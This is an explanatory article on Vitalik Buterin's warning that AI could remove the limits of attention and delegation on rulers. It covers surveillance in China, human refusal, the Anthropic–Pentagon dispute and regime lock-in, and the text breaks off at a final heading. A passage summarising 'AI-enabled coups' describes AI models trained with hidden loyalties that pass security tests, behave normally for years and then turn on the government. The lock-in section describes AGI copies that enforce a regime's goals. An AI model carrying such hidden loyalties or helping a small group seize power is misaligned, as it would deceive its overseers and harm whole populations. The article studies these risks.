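# "The sky is near, the emperor is everywhere": Vitalik Buterin's warning about AI surveillance

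## The proverb, the essay and the argument

Vitalik Buterin's essay *My techno-optimism* (November 2023) includes a short passage on artificial intelligence and political power, headed "The sky is near, the emperor is everywhere". Buterin is a programmer and co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, a ledger that many computers keep jointly without a central operator. His heading reverses a Chinese proverb, 天高皇帝远 (*tian gao huangdi yuan*), "the sky is high, the emperor is far away", which is about places that a central government cannot reach. Buterin warns that AI could leave no such places, because a government that had it might be able to watch everybody and might no longer need the soldiers and officials who now carry out its orders.

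### The proverb

ChinesePod's *天高皇帝远*, a dictionary entry for learners of Mandarin, explains that the proverb figuratively means the central government's reach does not extend to remote places. Many speakers say "the mountains are high" (山高皇帝远) instead of "the sky is high", and some think that form is older. Buterin's heading reverses the version with the sky. A widely repeated account traces the saying to Zhejiang, a province on China's east coast, during the Yuan dynasty (1271–1368), but it relies on a modern website rather than a dated text, so the origin is uncertain.

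People use the proverb in two different senses. For the version with mountains, Jyut Dictionary, an online dictionary of Cantonese, gives the sense of running one's own affairs without interference from a distant authority, and a darker sense, that justice is hard to get. In one of its example sentences, an employee who has moved to a branch office finds that nobody cares what anyone does in working hours. In another, a township government does whatever it wants because the central government is too far away to control it. Russian has a similar proverb, that God is high up and the tsar is far away. Speakers usually leave out the rhyming second half, in which a local official adds that he is near and that people should bow low to him.

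Distance from the court protected peasants who wanted to be left alone, but it also protected magistrates who wanted to rob them. Buterin acknowledges that where no faraway power enforces uniform laws, there is room for "local hegemons to steal and oppress". He therefore makes only a modest claim for the old limits on power. They may often have made everyday government worse, but they limited the damage when the centre itself went bad, because a murderous order from the capital lost some of its force with distance and with every official who had to act on it. A reader troubled mainly by local abuses could accept all of this and still want a stronger centre, since a state that used cameras to catch thieving magistrates would be fixing a real problem. Buterin's case depends much more on the worst outcomes, and how long they might last, than on everyday government.

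Lei Ge, a historian at Hebei University, had reversed the proverb eight years before Buterin in *The Heavens are High and the Emperor is Near* (Lei, 2015). He argues that the emperors of the Qin and Han dynasties (221 BC to AD 220) worked hard to make ordinary people feel their presence. They went on tours of inspection, where commoners could come out to see them, and registered every household. Lei treats the far emperor and the near emperor as two conceptions of political relations within ancient Chinese despotism. According to a translator's note, the reversal is his own play on words, so it is not evidence that anyone at the time had a counter-proverb.

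The nearness Lei describes also differs in kind from Buterin's. It was largely a matter of ceremony and loyalty. The emperor wanted his subjects to believe that he himself, as distinct from his officials, cared for them, but he had no means of seeing what most of them were doing. In one of Lei's cases, from the reign of Emperor Wu of Han, an envoy named Xu Yan let people in two commanderies cast iron and boil brine for salt, and told them falsely that the emperor had ordered it. At court, his defence was that an envoy beyond the frontier may use his own judgement. Zhong Jun, who argued the case against him, replied that the whole country was now one state and every place in it belonged to the emperor, so Xu could not have been beyond any frontier. Despite this claim to total power, the court seems to have learned of the deception only after Xu had come home and reported what he had done.

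### The essay and its occasion

Buterin, who created Ethereum at 19, according to Fortune (2023), published the essay of about 10,000 words on 27 November 2023. He quotes the proverb in Chinese characters, perhaps because he taught himself Mandarin while travelling.

Two events that autumn lay behind the essay. In October the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto", which called for enthusiasm about technology and markets and attacked what he saw as an ideology of stagnation. In November the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, tried to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the staff revolted. Fortune presents the essay as a response to Andreessen. Unchained, an outlet that covers cryptocurrency, presents it as a response to the rift at OpenAI, which it attributes largely to a split between effective altruists, who try to work out how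 to do the most good, and effective accelerationists. Buterin opens with the manifesto and then brings in OpenAI as a similar debate, so Fortune's account is closer to the text. He later uses the OpenAI affair to argue against small ruling groups.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the movement that wants people to develop technology, including AI, as fast as possible. Buterin has a good deal of sympathy with it. He thinks American regulators are far too slow to approve medicines, and he says he departs from open enthusiasm for progress "with a heavy heart". But he argues that some kinds of technology improve the world much more reliably than others, and that people pursuing profit will not automatically choose those kinds. His alternative, d/acc, is to speed up technologies that favour defence and do not depend on a central authority. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised,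 democratic or differential, the last meaning that people should choose which technologies to speed up instead of speeding up all of them alike.

The proverb passage comes just before Buterin introduces d/acc. The essay begins with the benefits of technology, with rising life expectancy as the main example and climate change as the main exception. Buterin concedes that people who feared earlier inventions, such as the printing press and the aeroplane, turned out on balance to be wrong, so he has to explain why AI is an exception. He gives three reasons, and the proverb passage contains the last.

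Buterin starts with the risk of extinction. A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, would have reason to gather resources and protect itself under a very wide range of goals, and humans could be in the way. Buterin calls this hypothesis speculative but worth at least a little worry, and cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5 to 10 per cent on average. He then asks whether people would want to live alongside such machines even if they survived. His example is the Culture, the civilisation in Iain Banks's science-fiction novels, where AIs called Minds run everything and humans live pleasantly but decide nothing important. He thinks it is very hard to design a friendly world under superintelligent AI in which people are anything other than "pets".

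The emperor requires fewer assumptions than these two dangers. Extinction requires an AI that turns on its makers, and the Culture requires AIs that have outgrown them. The third danger requires only that AI works and does what its owner wants, so somebody who regards superintelligence as a fantasy could still find the passage troubling. If engineers learned to make AI perfectly obedient, they would remove one of Buterin's fears but make this one more pressing, because it would then matter more whom the AI obeyed.

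### The argument in steps

Buterin wrote the passage as continuous prose. Set out in order, with a note on where he is observing and where he is forecasting, the argument goes like this:

1. Three limits restrain a ruler, even a despot. The limit of distance is the difficulty of reaching faraway places. The limit of attention is the ruler's inability to watch and understand everything that subjects do. The limit of delegation is the need to act through people, who may misreport, bend or refuse orders. In a large empire especially, these limits always leave some places with a degree of practical freedom. This is an observation about history.
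2. In the twentieth century, modern transport made distance a much weaker constraint. This is an observation too. Buterin adds that the totalitarian empires of the 1940s were in part a result, which is an interpretation, and he gives it half a sentence.
3. AI may remove the limit of attention, because machines can gather information on a vast scale and then interpret it. This is a forecast. Buterin ties it to something that he says governments already do, which is to let a protest go ahead and quietly track down the participants afterwards.
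4. Robot forces may remove the limit of delegation. At present a dictator depends on the "human in the loop", a person who has to decide before a system acts and who may decide against him. If armies are robots, that check is gone. This is a forecast, on the condition that such armies come to exist.
5. Opponents of the regime then have no distant corner in which to hide and regroup, and the regime could last indefinitely. Buterin's term is "locked in". Lock-in is a state of affairs, here a regime, that nobody can any longer change from inside or outside. This is a forecast, and it depends on steps 3 and 4.

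Buterin hedges unevenly. He opens the paragraph on AI with an unqualified "With AI, no longer", then writes of what automation "may mean" and of consequences that "could be dire". There "may be no place to hide", and a totalitarian regime "may well" keep its hold for ever. After the opening, only the sentence about robot armies lacks a softening verb, and it is conditional on an "if". He is describing a possibility that he takes seriously, so it would be wrong to summarise him as predicting permanent tyranny.

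Buterin offers little evidence for the historical starting point in the passage itself, but he gives some later. He credits mountains with much of Switzerland's success in keeping power local, and with the independence of the stateless peoples of Zomia, a highland region of Asia that James C. Scott wrote about in *The Art of Not Being Governed*. These cases mainly support the point about distance, or more exactly about the difficulty of getting an army up a hill. They offer less support for the points about attention and delegation, which rest on the general experience of governing through other people, as in the example of Xu Yan and his salt.

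Either of steps 3 and 4 can be true without the other. A regime with total surveillance that still relied on conscripts would know exactly who was protesting in the square, but the conscripts might refuse to shoot. A regime with robot soldiers but poor information would have an obedient army and little idea where to send it. Both would be more dangerous than earlier regimes, but each would still have a weakness that its opponents could use. Buterin's strongest conclusion requires both weaknesses to disappear.

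The argument also needs a change of scale. Buterin has a single country in mind when he describes control by a small elite, but in the last step he describes a regime with enough control "over the world". People can flee a national tyranny, however thorough it is, and other states can bring it down, as the Allies brought down Nazi Germany. To last forever, a regime would have to govern the globe, or at least face no rival strong enough to threaten it. Buterin does not explain in the passage how any government would reach that position.

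Step 3 rests on a comparison with business. Buterin notes that OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, or one employee for every 200,000 customers. His "basic fear" is that the same kinds of managerial technology will let a political elite of 500, or even a board of five, tightly control an entire country. In a country of a hundred million, each member of that board would have 20 million subjects. The figures show that software can let a small staff serve a very large number of customers. They are weaker evidence about ruling, partly because a company can leave enforcement to the police and the courts, which employ many people. Customers also sign up with OpenAI and type in their requests voluntarily, whereas dissidents try to escape notice.

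## How AI could lift the limit of attention

To keep watch on a population, a government has to collect information, work out what it means, decide whom to pursue and then act against them. A failure at any of these steps protects people. For example, a camera does a dissident no harm if nobody looks at the recording. Buterin suggests in *My techno-optimism* that attention may stop constraining rulers. He is thinking mainly of the second step, interpretation, which only people could do until recently.

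### From listeners to cameras

East Germany gives an idea of how many people mass surveillance required. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and, by the usual estimates, between 170,000 and 190,000 informants in a country of some 16.4 million. There was one staff member for every 180 inhabitants and one informant for every 90 or so. Tape recorders could collect some of the conversations, but an officer still had to listen to the tapes, so hearing twice as many conversations required roughly twice as many listeners.

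Chinese internet companies later ran into the same limit. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), reviewers at government agencies and technology firms initially read posts and deleted those they judged politically sensitive. By 2023, China's 1.05 billion internet users wrote far more than reviewers could read, and large platforms such as WeChat and Weibo had turned to AI for censorship.

Surveillance data has meanwhile become cheap to collect. Valentin Weber's *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (2025) reports that China has 700 million surveillance cameras, one for every two citizens, and more mobile phones than people. No government could hire enough staff to monitor them all.

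### The price of looking

AI models can look at the pictures instead, and the price is falling fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test of AI models has fallen about 13-fold a year. On one multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, a score of 75% cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, $0.0004.

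Suppose a government has a model examine one still frame from each of China's 700 million cameras, and each frame costs as much as one of those exam questions. Checking every camera once would cost $280,000. Checking them all every hour would cost about $2.5 billion a year, or $1.75 per resident, and checking them every minute would cost about $147 billion a year. If people did the hourly checks and spent five seconds on each frame, the government would need 2.9 million of them working eight-hour shifts every day. Checks every minute would require 175 million people.

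The price per frame is the weakest part of this estimate. The exam consists of text, and a picture might cost more, or much less, since spotting a crowd is easier than PhD-level chemistry and a smaller model could do it. The estimate also leaves out cameras, networks and storage, and an hourly frame would miss nearly everybody who walked past. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

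It is clearer that prices are falling than exactly how high they are. According to Roodman and Bye, prices fall fastest just after models first reach a given standard, and two years later the decline has slowed to 4.7-fold a year. Even at that slower rate, the cost of a round every minute would drop from $147 billion to under $7 billion in two years.

### Language models in police work

Chinese police have begun to use large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to search surveillance footage. Weber writes that the latest models, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, let officers search hundreds of thousands of cameras for a person in a green hoodie, or check whether a particular car has done anything unusual in the past week. Older face-recognition systems look for a face that the police already have on file. With a language model, an officer can ask an open question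 in ordinary words, as he might ask colleagues who had watched all the footage.

Some systems do more than search. In March 2025 the technology company Lenovo introduced a city-management system in which a central AI agent, a program that makes decisions and carries them out, coordinates other agents. Wuyishan and Yichang are the first two cities to adopt it. People there still set the goals and approve crucial decisions, and Chinese police follow the maxim "digital assistants, not digital deciders". Much of Weber's article describes what the products can do, so it is better evidence of what the authorities want than of what they have achieved.

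The same systems also let the central government watch its own officials. Chinese leaders want to see events directly rather than rely on reports from layers of bureaucrats who play down riots and exaggerate successes. Joint data systems around Beijing and Shanghai already cover more than a fifth of the population. But cities bought their technology from different firms, and police software often does not work with other departments' software in the same city. Information from Tibet still reaches Beijing through the bureaucracy.

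### Could 500 officials watch a country?

When Buterin wrote, OpenAI had one employee for every 200,000 customers. The Stasi had one officer for every 180 inhabitants of East Germany. If AI let a secret police force watch as many people per officer as OpenAI served per employee, it would need about a thousandth of the Stasi's staff to watch the same population.

However, OpenAI's willing customers do every part of the chain except interpretation themselves, while a secret police has to do all of it, against people who hide and lie. A secret police also has more trouble finding its mistakes. Customers who get a bad answer complain, usually sincerely, but people accused of plotting will protest their innocence whether or not they are guilty, so the police learn little from their protests.

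A board of five would also have limited attention. It could read only a small fraction of what the system found, so it would have to rely on summaries, and whoever designed or adjusted the model would decide what went into them. The comparison with OpenAI makes it plausible that 500 people could direct the interpretation of data about a whole country, but it offers little reason to think that they would not need anyone else.

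### Tracing people after a protest

Buterin mentions the tactic of tracing protesters afterwards. This lets a government avoid pictures of policemen beating a crowd. It also takes away the protesters' safety in numbers, because police who cannot arrest 5,000 people in a square can visit them one by one over the following months if they know their names.

China did something close to this in 2022. In November, people in several cities protested against the covid lockdowns, holding up blank sheets of paper to express dissent without writing anything forbidden. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how Beijing announced a sweeping relaxation of the rules on 7 December, while the authorities detained or pressured some of the protesters. The case is good evidence of the tactic, but not of how much AI contributed to it.

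Technology's role is clearer in Russia. Nikolay Glukhin staged a solo demonstration in Moscow in 2019. The metro's surveillance system identified him, and police arrested him a week after the protest. He took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2023 that mass facial recognition without strict legal safeguards violates the right to privacy, but Russia had already stopped recognising the court.

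Individual cases cannot show whether such technology reduces protest overall. The best evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition in China. The study took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports and matched them by place and date with police purchases of facial-recognition AI. It identified these purchases from almost three million government contracts. One contract, signed by a police department in Heilongjiang province, was for a system to cover at least 30 million people.

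Police bought more AI after unrest in their prefecture, the level of government below a province. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), police purchases of AI rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it rather than preparing for it.

It is harder to tell whether the AI then reduced unrest. Police buy most of their AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make it look as if AI caused protests. Beraja and colleagues got round this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people take to the streets when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. They found that weather that usually favours unrest produced less of it where the police had already bought more AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the effect of the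 weather by about a quarter, and AI together with high-resolution cameras cut it by half. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest.

The finding about cameras fits Buterin's argument well, because the pictures seem to have mattered only once software could interpret them. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the police had no clear effect on unrest, which makes it less likely that good local government explains both the technology and the lower unrest. Police forces that bought AI also hired fewer officers afterwards, and a larger share of their recruits went into desk jobs.

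The effect is moderate and the estimate is rough, with a standard error about half the size of the effect. The unrest data end in 2020, before police had today's language models. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability primarily to AI. They also found that firms with such contracts produced about 49% more software within two years and became three times as likely to start exporting, so a government that buys AI because it fears protest may help equip other governments.

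### Censored data

The political scientist Eddie Yang argues that repression spoils the data used to train AI. To test this, he scored ten million Weibo posts with a model that a Chinese social-media company uses to detect politically sensitive content, as Henry Farrell describes in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023). Yang reports that AI censors less accurately where there has been more censorship and repression, and that the loss of accuracy is greater in a crisis (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, 2023). People who are afraid do not write what they think, so the training data contains few examples of dissent, and the model misses it when a crisis brings it into the open.

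Adding more posts of the same kind barely helped, but adding Chinese-language material from Twitter, where people had discussed similar subjects without censorship, did. In effect, discussion in free countries supplied the examples that people in China had been too afraid to post. Farrell points out, however, that conversation abroad differs from what people in China would say if they could speak freely.

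Better AI solves part of this problem. A general language model trained on the open internet has already learned from a great deal of free political argument, so it starts with much of what the Twitter posts provided. It should also handle better the puns and euphemisms that, according to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese users keep inventing to get past censors. Yang argues in *Authoritarianism could poison AI* that changes to algorithms, computing power or the amount of data are not enough. His argument is strongest for opinions that people never express, because these leave no text for a model to analyze.

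A government can fail to prevent even a large public event that it has on camera. In 2024 tens of thousands of students in Henan province began cycling 65 kilometres at night from Zhengzhou to the old city of Kaifeng. Weber writes that the authorities could follow the rides for weeks with drones and cameras but still failed to prevent the crowds. Yang's objection has much less force against tracing people after a protest, because people can hide an opinion by keeping quiet but have to cover their faces and leave their phones at home to hide where they have been.

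### False alarms

Protest organisers are rare, so even an accurate system for finding them would mostly flag other people. Imagine a country of 50 million people, 5,000 of them organisers, and a system that flags 99% of organisers and clears 99% of everyone else. It would flag 4,950 organisers and 499,950 of the other 49,995,000 people, so only about one flagged person in a hundred would be an organiser.

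Anastasopoulos and Lian use the same proportion, one real threat per 10,000 citizens, and conclude that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic. This is too strong. The arithmetic depends on the error rate, and better AI might lower it:

| Accuracy | Organisers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Organisers among those flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 4,950 | 499,950 | 1% |
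| 99.9% | 4,995 | 49,995 | 9% |
| 99.99% | about 5,000 | about 5,000 | 50% |
| 99.999% | about 5,000 | about 500 | 91% |

It is doubtful that any system could reach the lower rows, more because of what the data contain than because of computing power. Two women may phone the same people and visit the same café, one to plan a demonstration and the other a wedding. If nothing in their records distinguishes them, a better model cannot tell them apart. A second 99% test, applied only to people already flagged, would cut the number of innocent people among them to about 5,000 if the two tests made unrelated mistakes. But someone who looks suspicious in phone records will often look suspicious on camera too. People also change their habits once they learn what the system looks for.

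The errors matter less to a government with more staff. With the Stasi's ratio of officers to inhabitants, a country of 50 million would have about 278,000 officers, and each would have fewer than two flagged people to investigate. Each member of an elite of 500 would have about 1,000. False alarms are therefore a bigger problem for the tiny ruling group Buterin describes than for a conventional police state, unless the group also lets machines do the checking.

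A ruthless government might punish everyone on the list without checking. But people who see loyal neighbours punished learn that obedience will not keep them safe. During the pandemic, China used health codes on people's phones to control who could travel. In 2022 officials in Henan reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian count such abuses among the grievances behind the demonstrations later that year.

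False alarms do little to protect people who have already protested in public, because the police start with pictures of a crowd in which nearly everyone took part and only need names. This is the tactic that worries Buterin, and AI is well suited to it. As Anastasopoulos and Lian accept, AI is much better at confirming who somebody is than at picking out future troublemakers among millions of ordinary citizens.

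### Informers and police officers

In a passage that Weber quotes, Minxin Pei, who studies China's security apparatus, credits the suppression of dissent to millions of informers and spies, many of them unpaid, more than to cameras or AI. "Without a network of this size, the system could not function," he writes. In *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, the Peace Research Institute Oslo likewise says that control in China still rests on neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations.

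Weber agrees with much of this. Police officers make sure that internet cafés record their customers' identity cards, and they visit Tibetans, Uyghurs and dissidents at home. Pei adds that Chinese surveillance is labour-intensive partly by design, because the party keeps several rival agencies so that no single one controls what the leaders know. Weber replies that AI can give the leaders another source of information, which the agencies have had no chance to slant, and that machines are beginning to act as well as watch. In March 2025 police in a district of Hangzhou introduced a humanoid robot for patrols. For now, robots are allowed to identify suspicious behaviour but not to arrest anybody.

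Better AI challenges Pei's argument most strongly on watching and sorting, where the fall in police hiring that Beraja and colleagues found already gives some support to his critics. AI can also impose some punishments without an officer, such as by disabling a ticket or turning a health code red. It is less able to replace an informer who hears what a friend says over dinner, or the policeman at the door.

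Iran has shown that cameras can do little once people stop fearing them. The government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, but many women kept breaking it. In January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. To survive, the regime needed men who were willing to shoot. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute its survival to extreme violence, including live ammunition and foreign militias, with a death toll that may have exceeded 30,000.

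## How AI could end the need for obedient people, and whether control could last

The men who fired on the crowds in Iran could have refused, as could their officers and the clerks who kept the payroll. Every ruler so far has had to persuade, pay or frighten such people, and some still lie, stall or change sides. Buterin thinks this limit of delegation restrains dictators both at home and abroad.

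### People who refused

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin credits humans in the loop with preventing nuclear wars, allowing the Berlin Wall to open and saving lives during the Holocaust, but he gives no details. The best-known nuclear case is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a satellite system reported incoming American missiles. He correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. But Petrov could not launch anything himself, and nobody knows what the Soviet leaders would have done if he had reported the attack as real, so it is probably too strong to say that he prevented a nuclear war.

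The night the Berlin Wall opened shows the check at work more clearly. On the evening of 9 November 1989, Günter Schabowski, who spoke for the East German leadership, announced that citizens could travel to the West. When a journalist asked when this took effect, he said immediately. The leaders had meant people to start applying for visas the next day, but crowds went straight to the crossings. At Bornholmer Strasse, Harald Jäger, the Stasi lieutenant colonel in charge of passport control, phoned his superiors repeatedly. They told him only to let the loudest people out and stamp their papers so they could not return. The crowd kept growing. At about half past eleven, fearing that somebody would get hurt, Jäger had his men open the barrier.

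Jäger had been told to keep the border shut, not to shoot, and he ignored the instruction because he could see what it was leading to. A machine with the same instruction would have kept the gate closed until somebody changed its orders. That might not have saved the regime, which had already lost control of the streets of Leipzig and could no longer count on Soviet troops, but it would have given the leaders a night to think.

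The Holocaust offers evidence on both sides. In 1943 Georg Duckwitz, a German diplomat in Copenhagen, leaked the date of a planned round-up, and Danes ferried more than 7,000 Jews to Sweden. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes a German police battalion of roughly 500 men whose commander, before its first massacre in Poland, offered to excuse anybody who did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen accepted at once. Rulers can also replace those who refuse. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Army, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and the army went in under other officers.

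People are therefore an unreliable check on a ruler, but he cannot be sure in advance who will disobey. Refusal also spreads, since a soldier who sees another lower his rifle is more likely to lower his own. Copies of a single AI model would mostly respond alike, so a ruler could learn much more about the rest by testing one than he could with soldiers. Automating government offices would also end the quieter resistance of officials who lose a file out of pity or warn a family the night before an arrest.

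### Wars that need no excuse

Buterin takes a related point from 0xAlpha, a pseudonymous writer on AI and cryptocurrency. A ruler who needs people to fight has to give them a reason. 0xAlpha accepts that the reason is often only an excuse; crusaders who wanted land and loot, for example, said they were fighting for God. But even needing an excuse constrains a ruler somewhat, and Hitler himself spent years persuading Germans to fight for "living space". A commander of robots could ignore the feelings of his forces, as a chess player ignores those of his pawns. Buterin imagines a dictator who gets drunk at 10 p.m., reads insults about himself on Twitter at 11 and sends a robot fleet across the border by midnight.

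Russia's invasion of Ukraine suggests that the need for soldiers restrains long wars more than it restrains the decision to start one. When Vladimir Putin invaded in February 2022, many of his troops did not know they were going to war. Seven months later he called up 300,000 reservists, and hundreds of thousands of men left the country. A ruler with a robot army could avoid such a mobilisation, but he would still need people to run the factories, railways and power stations unless he had automated those as well.

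### How AI could help somebody seize power

Buterin starts with a dictator or a small elite already in power. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could help such rulers seize power, even in an established democracy. A coup normally needs many helpers, any of whom may refuse to take part or reveal the plot. If AI could do their work better than people can, a very small group, or even one person, could carry out a coup without them.

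Most simply, a head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him alone. He would have to do this openly, while generals, judges and legislators still had their own people who could stop him. Hidden loyalties would avoid this problem. For example, the head of an AI company could have its models trained to serve him secretly. The models would pass the army's security tests, work normally for years and then turn on the government when he chose. A third danger is that a few officials or executives could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design until nobody else could compete.

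All of this is a forecast about AI more capable than today's, and no such coup has happened. The idea of hidden loyalties adds most to Buterin's argument, because it shows how the check could disappear before anybody noticed. Until AI can build and install its own successors, though, people must train the models and connect them to the weapons, and they can refuse too.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

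In 2026 one supplier did refuse, although its customer was an elected government and not a dictator. Anthropic makes the AI model Claude, which American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. Its terms for military users banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that the law was not written for.

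On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it still refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label.

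Anthropic's refusal delayed the Pentagon by about nine weeks. In mid-February Claude was still the only model on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). OpenAI announced a deal on the day of Trump's order. By 1 May eight companies had signed agreements for classified networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies, excluding Anthropic* (2026). The companies accepted "any lawful use", the standard that Anthropic had resisted, according to a New York Times story in the Miami Herald.

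The government had a serious argument. A Pentagon spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a product on which missions depend. Voters can't remove the head of a software company as they can a president, so a company that could veto military operations would itself hold a good deal of unaccountable power.

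Anthropic's refusal was also much weaker than Jäger's, because he could see the crowd and controlled the gate. The limits on Claude were purely contractual, and the California court found that Anthropic could not enforce them technologically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a stronger arrangement, in which OpenAI runs its models in the cloud and has software to check for forbidden uses. However, the contract permits "all lawful purposes", and The Intercept (2026) warns readers not to expect any proof that the limits hold.

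The courts have split over the punishment. On 27 August the California court set aside one designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and that Anthropic had no back door into deployed models. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a broader law, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

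On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

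Whoever wins, the Pentagon will not have to buy AI on Anthropic's terms. Even the California court accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes. The case is about whether the government may punish a company for refusing, which matters because fear of punishment would discourage other companies from refusing.

Suppliers could therefore partly replace officials who refuse orders, but only if several suppliers refused together. *AI-enabled coups* recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that no single company can plant a hidden loyalty in all of them. Having several providers also makes it easier to replace one that objects. But the appeals court noted that the Pentagon cannot use AI that stays "trapped in amber", so it will need new versions, and somebody will have to agree to make them. Employees of OpenAI and Google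 filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, so engineers are less united in their consent than the list of contracts suggests.

### What a lasting regime has to survive

A ruler who no longer needed obedient people would be hard to overthrow, and Buterin concludes that such a regime might even stay "locked in" forever. To last that long, it would have to survive its leader's death, gradual changes of mind among those who run it, revolt from below and pressure from other countries.

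Past totalitarian regimes did badly on this list. The economist Bryan Caplan points out in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies, while the Soviet Union and China softened after Stalin and Mao died and less fanatical men took over. In his summary of the chapter on Econlib (2005), Caplan writes that to last, a regime needs successors who still believe in it. But as long as freer countries exist, it has to expose those successors to "demoralizing outside influences" or fall dangerously far behind its rivals.

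AI might weaken both halves of the dilemma. A regime whose machines did its research would have less need to send clever young people abroad, and it might not need a human successor. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman develop the second possibility in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever human minds can do. Written constitutions drift because each generation reads them differently, but an AGI could hold a detailed record of what a regime's founders wanted, including how they would have judged new cases, and copy it exactly. Many copies kept in different places could regularly check one another and repair an error in any one of them. Other AGIs could staff the police and the army to put down revolts.

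Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that it would be technically feasible for an institution of this kind to pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They don't claim that this will happen. Their argument assumes that people have learned how to give an AGI the goals they intend, and a mistake at that stage would be preserved along with everything else. It also assumes that a dictator would trust a machine with his legacy, though he might trust it more than he trusts his sons.

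### From one country to the world

*AGI and Lock-in* largely assumes that outside rivals won't be a problem. In its main scenario, most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. Buterin also doesn't explain how a regime would go from ruling one country to ruling the world, which no totalitarian state has come close to doing. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, a regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then eliminate both outside competition and resistance at home.

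Caplan's estimates depend heavily on this step. He gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. His figure drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. In a passage he reprinted on Econlib (2008), he admits that such an estimate involves a good deal of guesswork. He was also not thinking mainly of AI.

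Independent rivals give a regime's opponents somewhere to go, which is the best reason to doubt the word "forever". It is a weaker reason to expect any particular tyranny to fall. North Korea has had a much richer, democratic and hostile neighbour since the late 1980s, yet it has passed power from father to son twice. Tens of thousands of North Koreans have reached the South, but they have not been able to change the government they left, and nuclear weapons now make an invasion very unlikely. AI could create more regimes like this one. If enough countries became like it and returned each other's fugitives, dissidents could run out of refuges even if no one ruled the world.

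A single regime could also come to rule the world if one country's lead in AI left its rivals unable to defend themselves. This is more likely if the leader pulls ahead quickly and others are slow to copy its technology. Rivals who saw it coming would have strong reasons to steal the technology, form an alliance or attack while they still could.

### Disobedient AI and opponents with AI

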